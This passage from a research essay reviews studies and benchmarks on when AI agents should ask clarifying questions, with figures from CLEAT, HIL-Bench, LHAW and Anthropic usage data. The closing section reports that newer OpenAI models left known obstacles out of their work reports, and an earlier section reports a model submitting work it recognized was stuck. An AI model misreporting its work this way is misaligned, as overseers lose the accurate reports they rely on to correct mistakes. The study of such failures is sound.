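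Measures of information have the same weakness. *CLEAT* gives the example of two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user has to arrive helps to choose between them, whereas asking which airline the user prefers doesn't, even though the answer may reveal a good deal about the user.

An agent can also go wrong by considering only one question at a time. Suppose a mistake would waste 2,000 minutes, while handing the job back to the manager would take 20 minutes of the manager's time. The words "inactive" and "archive" each have two equally likely readings, and the agent has to get both right. After an answer about either word, the chance of a mistake is still 50 percent, so the agent would still hand the job back. Neither question saves any time alone, so the agent never asks, even though getting both answers would take 10 minutes and save 20.

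This problem is older than language models. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (2013), which applies the value of information to a computer receptionist, points out that calculating this value exactly requires covering every possible sequence of observations. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also look only one step ahead, an approach they call practical but short-sighted. When a request raises two or three doubts, an agent could avoid the problem by also estimating the value of asking about all of them in one message.

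### Training a model to ask

These calculations take many model calls for each decision. Training can build something like their result into a model instead. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B to watch another agent handle simulated customer service. After each of the agent's actions, the small model decides whether to ask the user something. Its reward for a question is

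R = (1/L) [log P(goal | context, question, answer) − log P(goal | context)]

where P is the probability that the small model assigns to a written statement of what the user really wants, and L is the length of that statement. The reward is zero if the model does not ask. It is negative if the exchange makes the true goal look less likely, so training discourages idle questions. The simulated user gave details only in reply to specific questions, because a more talkative user would have made generic questions pay too.

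Without any questions, the agent solved 15.4 percent of the tasks. When the small model assisted it before training, the model asked an average of 4.2 questions per task, and the agent solved 14.9 percent. After training, the model asked 1.3 questions per task, and the agent solved 17.8 percent. Averaged over five agents, success rose from 23.6 to 27.3 percent, with 0.3 extra steps per task.

These gains are small, and the tests covered only 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. But the first agent solved only 18 percent even when it received the user's full intentions at the start, so better questions could not have helped it much. A more serious limitation for the shop is that the model asks after it acts, which works well after a search that found nothing but not after it has erased the accounts.

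In *CLEAT*, the value of a question depends on what it does for the task, not on what it reveals. During training, the agent continues the same conversation several times, with the same hidden user goal. In some continuations, it begins by asking a given question z. In the others, it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking a question of its own. The value of z is

g(z) = average payoff after asking z − average payoff without this step

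A second, very small model learns to predict g(z) from the conversation. In use, the agent asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero.

The comparison is with what this particular agent would have done, so it reflects how well the agent uses an answer. In one travel task, the user answered that they wanted "the same airline logo on every plane". Before training, the agent copied the phrase into its search, which did not work. After training, it chose a matching itinerary, so the same answer was useful only to the trained agent. The researchers therefore kept measuring the value of questions while the agent learned. When they stopped updating the predictions early, scores fell by 1 to 7 percentage points in the six settings they compared.

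The researchers also tried using information gain to decide which questions the agent should practise. Scores were lower in all six settings, and for airline tasks they fell from 35 to 23 percent, below the score with no guidance. They suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task.

### Good judgment or a habit of asking

On IN3, a collection of vague and complete instructions, the agent trained with *CLEAT* asked about 85.6 percent of the vague ones. An agent that asks about nearly everything could reach the same figure. But the trained agent also made the right decision, to ask or to go ahead, on 83.95 percent of all the instructions, compared with 65.7 percent before training. If v is the share of vague instructions in the test and s is the share of complete ones on which the agent went ahead, then

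0.856v + (1 − v)s = 0.8395

If half of the instructions were vague, the agent went ahead on 82 percent of the complete ones. If nine out of ten were vague, it still went ahead on 69 percent. It would have asked about most of the complete ones only if more than 95 percent of the instructions were vague, so it probably wasn't asking just out of habit.

Overall accuracy can be misleading, however. If an agent asked about every instruction, its accuracy would equal the share of instructions that are vague. With nine out of ten instructions vague, it would score 90 percent and beat the trained agent without using any judgment. Reporting results separately for vague and complete instructions avoids this problem.

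Like the test with two databases, a test could keep the instruction and the doubt the same and change only the consequences of a mistake. This would show whether an agent reacts to more than the wording. If the agent has a 15 percent chance of misreading the instruction and asking takes 5 minutes, it should go ahead when a mistake would take 20 minutes to undo, and ask when undoing it would take 40 minutes or be impossible. Researchers could also change how long the agent must wait for an answer, for instance by telling it that the manager is in a meeting until four o'clock.

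More reasoning does not seem to produce this kind of judgment by itself. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at higher reasoning-effort settings, and that the extra reasoning did not consistently improve its answers. They think the model uses the extra reasoning to work on its answer rather than to consider whether it needs more information.

### The cost of too many questions

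Suppose the shop gives its agent 100 instructions, and the agent would misread five of them, wasting 40 minutes each time. If the agent never asks, the mistakes waste 200 minutes. Asking about every instruction takes 500 minutes, at five minutes per question. If the agent asks about 15 instructions, including four of the five it would have misread, the questions take 75 minutes and the remaining mistake wastes 40, for a total of 115. Most of the benefit therefore comes from not asking about clear instructions.

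Each additional question may also be a greater burden than the last. A manager who has answered ten needless questions may stop reading carefully and miss an important one, such as whether to erase data. The agent may also sit idle while it waits for a reply. Answers tend to become less useful as the work proceeds, so if a question stays in the manager's inbox too long, the answer may come too late to help much.

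Asking too many questions can make an agent's work worse. When Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions an agent could ask, its success rate rose from about 15 percent with none to over 21 percent with a moderate number, then levelled off or fell. They attribute the decline to irrelevant exchanges that fill the agent's input and distract it from the task.

An agent can get most of the benefit of asking from a few questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method in a simulated kitchen, where an agent prepares meals for people with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The agent satisfied about half of the preferences, nearly as many as an agent that always asked, and it asked one eleventh as many questions. When it also had examples of other people's preferences, it satisfied between 56 and 59 percent, while an agent trained to ask questions satisfied 44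 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Asking carried almost no penalty in this experiment, so the agent stopped because it expected the next answer to make hardly any difference.

There is also a security cost, since any channel that brings answers to an agent can bring it hostile text as well.

### What OpenAI prescribes

Developers also set out in writing when their models should ask clarifying questions. One example is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version discusses the risk that an assistant pursues the wrong goal because it has misunderstood the task, such as deleting all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop" (OpenAI, 2025). Under the Model Spec, the assistant should work out which actions are sensitive to its assumptions about what the user wants,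 and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". The document treats errors in carrying out a task as a separate risk.

This is close to the rule for the value of information, in which an answer has value only if it could change the action. The Model Spec also has a guideline on stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions, which *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists for an earlier version. Under this guideline, the right behaviour depends on the estimated harm of a wrong assumption compared with the burden of asking for more input. This is the comparison between L and c, but the model still has to judge how bad a mistake would be and how much the user would mind a question. The guideline also includes stating assumptions, one of the less burdensome alternatives to asking.

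OpenAI last announced changes to the Model Spec in August 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the changes clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and add a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The notes list no change to the guidance on clarifying questions.

A general policy can hardly be more exact, because the harm from a mistake and the burden of answering a question differ from one user to the next. The shop could be more exact by telling its agent that archived accounts cannot be restored, that the manager would rather answer three questions than lose one customer's data, and that nobody minds if a file has the wrong format. The agent would then have to estimate only the chance that it has misread the instruction.

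## Doubts that arise once the work has begun

Suppose the shop's agent asks what "inactive" means before acting, and the manager answers that it means no login for 90 days. The agent then opens the database and finds 60 wholesale customers who have never logged in because they order by phone. Some of them ordered last week. The agent could not have learned about these customers from the instruction, and the manager may have forgotten them.

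An agent that judges its understanding only once, before it starts, will miss doubts that arise later. It helps to look around first, since reading a database doesn't change it. But in longer jobs, the agent alternates between looking and acting. An agent repairing a program may find out what one part requires only after it has changed another, so it has to keep judging its understanding while it works.

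### Gaps that come to light during the work

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents notice such doubts. They started from 300 tasks that leading models could usually do. Half were changes to real programs, and half were questions to answer by querying a database. Trained annotators then removed information the tasks depended on, or made it vague or contradictory. This left three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in all.

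Of the gaps, 42 percent are omissions, such as a database question that asks about "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another 36 percent are ambiguities, such as which countries count as the Middle East. The remaining 22 percent are contradictions, such as a request for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric.

The agents could use a tool to question a simulated person. A Llama model behind the tool compared each question with a list of the task's gaps. If the question targeted a gap, the agent received the missing information. Otherwise it received only the words "irrelevant question".

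The annotators had to avoid gaps that a good developer would fill correctly out of habit, such as how often a program should retry a failed request. The missing details also appeared nowhere else in the task. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that their reference models solved at most 5 percent of the time without asking, and that at least one model solved nearly 90 percent of the time when given all the missing details. Agents that fail therefore usually do so because they lack these details, not because the task is too hard.

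Claude Opus 4.6 was tested without access to the databases to check that the gaps come to light during the work. Given just the database questions and the tool for asking for clarification, it found 11 percent of the gaps, compared with 61 percent when it could explore the databases. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting parts are often in the question itself.

These figures describe only the benchmark. Its annotators deliberately created gaps of this kind, and an agent may be able to see a larger share of the gaps in ordinary requests at the start. Still, the result shows a limit to what an agent can achieve by restating an instruction or sampling several readings of it before acting. The agent would have to do this again whenever it learned something new about the task.

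### Counting missed gaps and needless questions together

An agent could find most of the gaps by asking about everything. Trinh and colleagues therefore use a version of the F1 score from Fang and colleagues' comparison. Their measure, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of precision, here the share of questions that target a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

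Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each identify a different gap. Its recall is 4/5, or 80 percent, and its precision is 4/50, or 8 percent. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5 percent, whereas the ordinary average of precision and recall is 44 percent. If the agent had found the same four gaps with five questions, its precision, recall and Ask-F1 would all be 80 percent.

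The measure gives every question the same weight, unlike the value-of-information rule, which weighs the value of an answer against the user's time. It also penalizes agents for combining doubts in one message, though a real manager might well prefer that. The tool matches each question to at most one gap, so an agent that raises two doubts together gets an answer to only one.

A bigger limitation is that every task's instruction has at least three gaps, so the agent always has good reason to ask something. Ask-F1 counts needless questions in these tasks, but it does not measure whether the agent would refrain from asking when the instruction is complete.

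### Results from April 2026

The table gives the results for four models, in percent. A task counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeded (pass@3).

| Model | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Database tasks* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
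| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| *Programming tasks* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |

The models did far worse when they had to find the missing information themselves, partly because overlooking one gap is enough to fail a task. A database task has four gaps on average. If an agent finds each gap with a probability of 61 percent, independently of the others, it finds all four in about 14 percent of runs, and in at least one of three runs about 36 percent of the time. This is close to the 39 percent that Claude Opus 4.6 solved. The same calculation gives about 1 percent for GPT-5.4, but it solved 17 percent, so the gaps it found must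 have been concentrated in certain tasks.

All four models solved far fewer of the programming tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about ordinary programming practice that they fill gaps with the usual solution without detecting them. A phrase like "quick pit stops" has no usual solution, so the gap is easier to detect.

They also had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by what went wrong, and they describe a different pattern for each family of models. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing that they were missing information. On database tasks they asked between one and two questions, although there were about four things to find out. In one case, GPT-5.4 had to find badges for mentorship but searched for any badge.

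Claude Opus 4.6 more often recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck, but submitted its work anyway. This would be a clear case of monitoring without control, but the evidence is thin. Trinh and colleagues found it in nine of the 20 database runs (45 percent) in which Claude had nobody to ask and pursued the wrong goal or made something up. When the models could ask, most of the difference between them disappeared, with the behavior appearing in eight of 20 such runs for Claude, 12 of 34 for GPT-5.3 Codex and 11 of 35 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

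Gemini averaged 6.6 questions per database task, but only about a third of them targeted a gap. Trinh and colleagues point out that being able to ask also changed how it failed when using its tools. Runs in which Gemini never made the decisive call fell from 28 to three, and runs with a wrong call fell from 19 to 14. Wrong calls therefore rose from 38 to 82 percent of these failures, even though there were fewer of them.

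### Training agents to find the gaps

Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B, a much smaller model, by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for good behaviour and the model gradually does more of it. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or about a gap the model had already resolved. At the end of the task, it also received a reward equal to the share of the gaps it had found.

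This reward is generous toward questions. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new one earns 0.3 points at once and adds 0.25 at the end. If q is the chance that a question succeeds, asking pays when

0.55q > 0.1(1 − q)

which is true whenever q is above about 15 percent. A model could therefore gain by asking five irrelevant questions for every useful one. A company whose managers have to answer the questions would probably want a larger penalty.

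Even so, the training improved precision as well as recall on tasks the model had not seen. The model also solved more of those tasks, although the reward did not depend on solving them. Trinh and colleagues trained separate versions on database tasks and on programming tasks, and each also improved on the other kind, though by less. They conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve by itself, rather than rules of thumb for one field.

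The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Both kinds of task have three to five gaps, and in both the tool answers only specific questions about one thing at a time. A model that had learned to ask several narrow questions in every task would also improve on both. Testing the trained model on tasks with no gaps could separate the two explanations, because a model that had learned to detect doubt should ask hardly anything. There were also only 30 test tasks of each kind, so a single task changes the success rate by more than three percentage points.

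### Progress by December 2026

Newer models do much better. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* is the benchmark's public ranking, and in December 2026 it included these scores:

| Model | Score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.67 | ±4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.33 | ±4.38 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.00 | ±4.48 |
| GPT 6 Astra | 65.32 | ±5.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.33 | ±5.62 |
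| GPT 5.4 | 9.67 | ±3.87 |

The scores are almost certainly the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three runs, not Ask-F1. In the April paper, GPT-5.4 solved 9 percent of all tasks and had an Ask-F1 of 34, so its score of 9.67 fits only the first measure. A score of 38.33 also corresponds to exactly 115 of 300 tasks.

The commentary that accompanies the ranking is older than the scores and still lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model, with 24 percent. The same model now has 38.33, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has gone from 20 to 35.33, so the test or the way Scale Labs runs it must have changed. Comparing the old 24 percent with the new top score of 79.67 would therefore exaggerate the progress. Within the December ranking, the best score is about twice that of Claude Opus 4.6, still a large improvement in less than a year. The improvement was uneven, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored slightly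 lower than Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT 5.6 Sol lower than GPT 5.5.

Since the missing details appear nowhere in the tasks, an agent can hardly solve them without asking. The best agents must now be finding every gap in most tasks in at least one of three runs. But a ranking by solved tasks doesn't count needless questions, so the agent that asks 50 questions per task could come first despite its heavy Ask-F1 penalty.

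Counting the best of three runs also overstates how well the agents would do in practice, because the shop manager gives the instruction once. If the runs of a task are independent, a score of 80 percent could reflect a single-run success rate anywhere from 41 to 80 percent. The rate is 41 percent if all tasks are equally hard, and 80 percent if an agent either always or never solves a given task. Developers may also have trained on some of the tasks, since 200 of the 300 are public.

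Scale Labs's prompt tells each agent that a knowledgeable person is available and instructs it to ask when it cannot find something out from its surroundings. The three prompts in *Ambig-SWE* showed that such encouragement can make some models ask far more often. The ranking therefore measures how well agents recognize gaps when encouraged to ask. An agent that receives only "archive the inactive customer accounts" may ask less.

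### What kind of information is missing

How urgent a question is depends on what information the agent lacks. *LHAW* distinguishes four kinds of omission. An instruction such as "Write the summary" leaves the goal open because it does not specify the audience or length. "List top customers" lacks a constraint, since "top" could refer to revenue or the number of orders. "Use the latest dataset" does not identify the input. "Send the report to the team" leaves out context, namely which team and whether to use email or chat.

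The researchers removed information from existing tasks and ran agents on each shortened version several times. They called a gap critical if the agents always failed, divergent if the agents sometimes succeeded or ended up with different results, and benign if the agents reliably inferred what was missing. The final collection has 285 versions. On the 100 that involve choosing and using software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14 percent of the tasks with critical gaps when it could not ask questions and 70 percent when it could. It solved 90 percent of those with benign gaps without asking, so questions could not have helped much there.

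Agents had more trouble with vague information than with missing information. One original task asks for column headings in sky blue and gives the colour code. A version with the information deleted just asks the agent to change the background colour, while a vague version asks for "a specific shade of blue". Across 233 candidate versions of simulated office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6 percent after deletions and 19.2 percent after vague replacements. The researchers suggest that vague phrases lead agents to make confident assumptions, whereas omissions are easier to notice.

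Huang and colleagues found the opposite when they compared ambiguous and missing information. The difference may arise because the vague phrases in *LHAW* often give an agent hardly more information than a deletion would. If an ambiguous instruction has only two possible readings, an agent has a fair chance of guessing right.

### How soon the answer has to come

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used 84 of these shortened tasks to measure how quickly an answer loses its value. For each model and task, they first counted how many actions the model needed with the complete instruction. They then gave it the shortened instruction and, without waiting for it to ask, supplied the missing information after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of that number of actions. The message read like an afterthought from the user, such as a remark that the file should be in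 a different format. In other runs, the agents had the information from the start or never received it. The study included more than 6,000 runs across four models and three collections of tasks.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of three runs succeeded. A case is one model working on one task. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests program repair.

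| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |

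In MCP-Atlas, an early answer about the goal was almost as good as a complete instruction, but an answer given once 70 percent of the work was done did not help. Answers about inputs helped less at first and still helped slightly until about halfway. The result for goals comes from only 18 cases, so the drop in success rate from 78 to 50 percent means five fewer successes.

The tasks in MCP-Atlas are also short, at 6 to 20 actions, so the first 10 percent of the work ends at the first action or, in the longest tasks, the second. The advice to ask about goals "before acting" is therefore almost literally right for these tasks.

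Gulati and colleagues explain the loss of value by how far the agent has already committed itself:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

Here C(t) is the share of the work so far that depends on the missing information. Nearly every step depends on the goal, but only some depend on a particular input. An agent that does not know which customer table to use can still read the documentation and work out the archiving command.

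The inequality assumes that the agent cannot undo its actions. That is true of an email to every customer, but not of most code changes. This may be why answers about goals still raised success in SWE-Bench Pro from 46 to 71 percent even near the end.

Gulati and colleagues' results contradict the claim in their abstract that any kind of answer after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking. In SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned of a constraint 90 percent of the way through the work succeeded in 68 percent of cases, compared with 56 percent for agents that never learned of it. Late answers about goals and inputs also helped there. In MCP-Atlas, agents that received an input at the 90 percent point succeeded less often than agents that never received it, 25 percent compared with 33 percent, but the difference amounts to about two cases out of 28.

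The SWE-Bench Pro results make late answers look somewhat better than they are. Some of the tasks take a single action, so an answer "at 90 percent" arrived at the same moment as one at 10 percent. A third collection, TheAgentCompany, simulates office work. Its tasks are so hard that agents solved only 20 percent of those in the goal group even with complete instructions, and the timing of answers about goals made no visible difference.

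Gulati and colleagues also recorded when agents asked questions unprompted in 300 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. They conclude that no model asks at the best time. This is plausible but unproven, because the recommended window comes mainly from other tasks. These sessions used tasks from TheAgentCompany, where an early answer about the goal had not helped.

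An agent does not always have to stop while it waits for an answer. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the model can continue with work that does not depend on the reply. The shop's agent could ask about the wholesale customers and meanwhile prepare the list of ordinary customers, which saves time without committing it to either answer.

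### Questions in everyday use

How often an agent asks also depends on what it believes about the user. *LHAW* added different notes to the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and compared 300 runs with each. Progress is the average share of a task's checkpoints the agent completed, and the gain is relative to agents that could not ask.

| Note about the user | Questions asked | Gain in progress (percentage points) |
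|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Sitting with the agent and waiting for questions | 266 | 25.6 |

Removing the note that the user was very busy added 62 questions and 6.6 points of progress. Adding a note that the user was waiting led to 80 more questions but only 2.3 more points. The agent averaged 0.99 questions per run when the gap was critical and the user was waiting, compared with 0.22 when the gap was benign and the user was busy. This roughly follows the value-of-information rule, although the notes included instructions on when to interrupt, so the agent was spared some of the weighing.

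Data from real users are harder to interpret, because nobody has a list of the gaps in their instructions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped more often than users interrupted it. According to Cosmic, a software vendor, the agent asked a question in 16.4 percent of turns (the stretches of work between two user messages) on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1 percent.

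Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. Claude may have one, but complex tasks also tend to take more steps, and an agent that asked questions at random, at the same rate per step, would ask more often in a longer turn. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

The reasons for stopping are more informative, though the percentages are estimates because Claude sorted the reasons from a large sample of turns. The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between possible approaches (35 percent of stops). Only 13 percent of its stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 12 percent were to ask for missing passwords or access. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). Some of these interruptions probably answered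 a question that the agent should have asked.

Experienced users rely more on such corrections. New users let Claude Code work without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose with experience, from 5 to about 9 percent. Working this way requires far fewer approvals, but users often notice a misunderstanding only after the agent has acted on it. If the agent has mistaken the goal, the correction may then come too late to help much.

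Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, Anthropic classified 0.8 percent as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a company that required confirmation before every irreversible action would interrupt someone about once in 125 actions. But the rate varies widely between agents, and one that sends emails all day would need a different arrangement.

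### Obstacles that agents leave out of their reports

If an agent neither asks nor waits for a correction, the manager depends on its final report to find out what went wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI found that its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, failed more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI's report on the models' safety tests, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers this behaviour in a section headed "Blocker Deception".

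According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new models left out "known obstacles" when reporting their work. The models had apparently noticed these obstacles. On most other alignment tests, they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra. So a model can do well on most tests of its behaviour, recognize that something has gone wrong, and still write as if the job were complete.

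Such an omission removes the last chance to correct a misunderstood instruction easily. Suppose the shop's agent cannot open the file that lists the wholesale customers, and applies the login rule to everyone. The manager can restore those customers' accounts the same afternoon if the agent reports that it couldn't open the file, but may hear about the mistake from a customer if it reports only "412 accounts archived".

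OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions. The models could evidently report the obstacles but often did not unless prompted, much like the agents that asked good questions only when a prompt required them to. The shop could similarly instruct its agent to list every file it could not open and every group of customers that the rule did not seem to fit.
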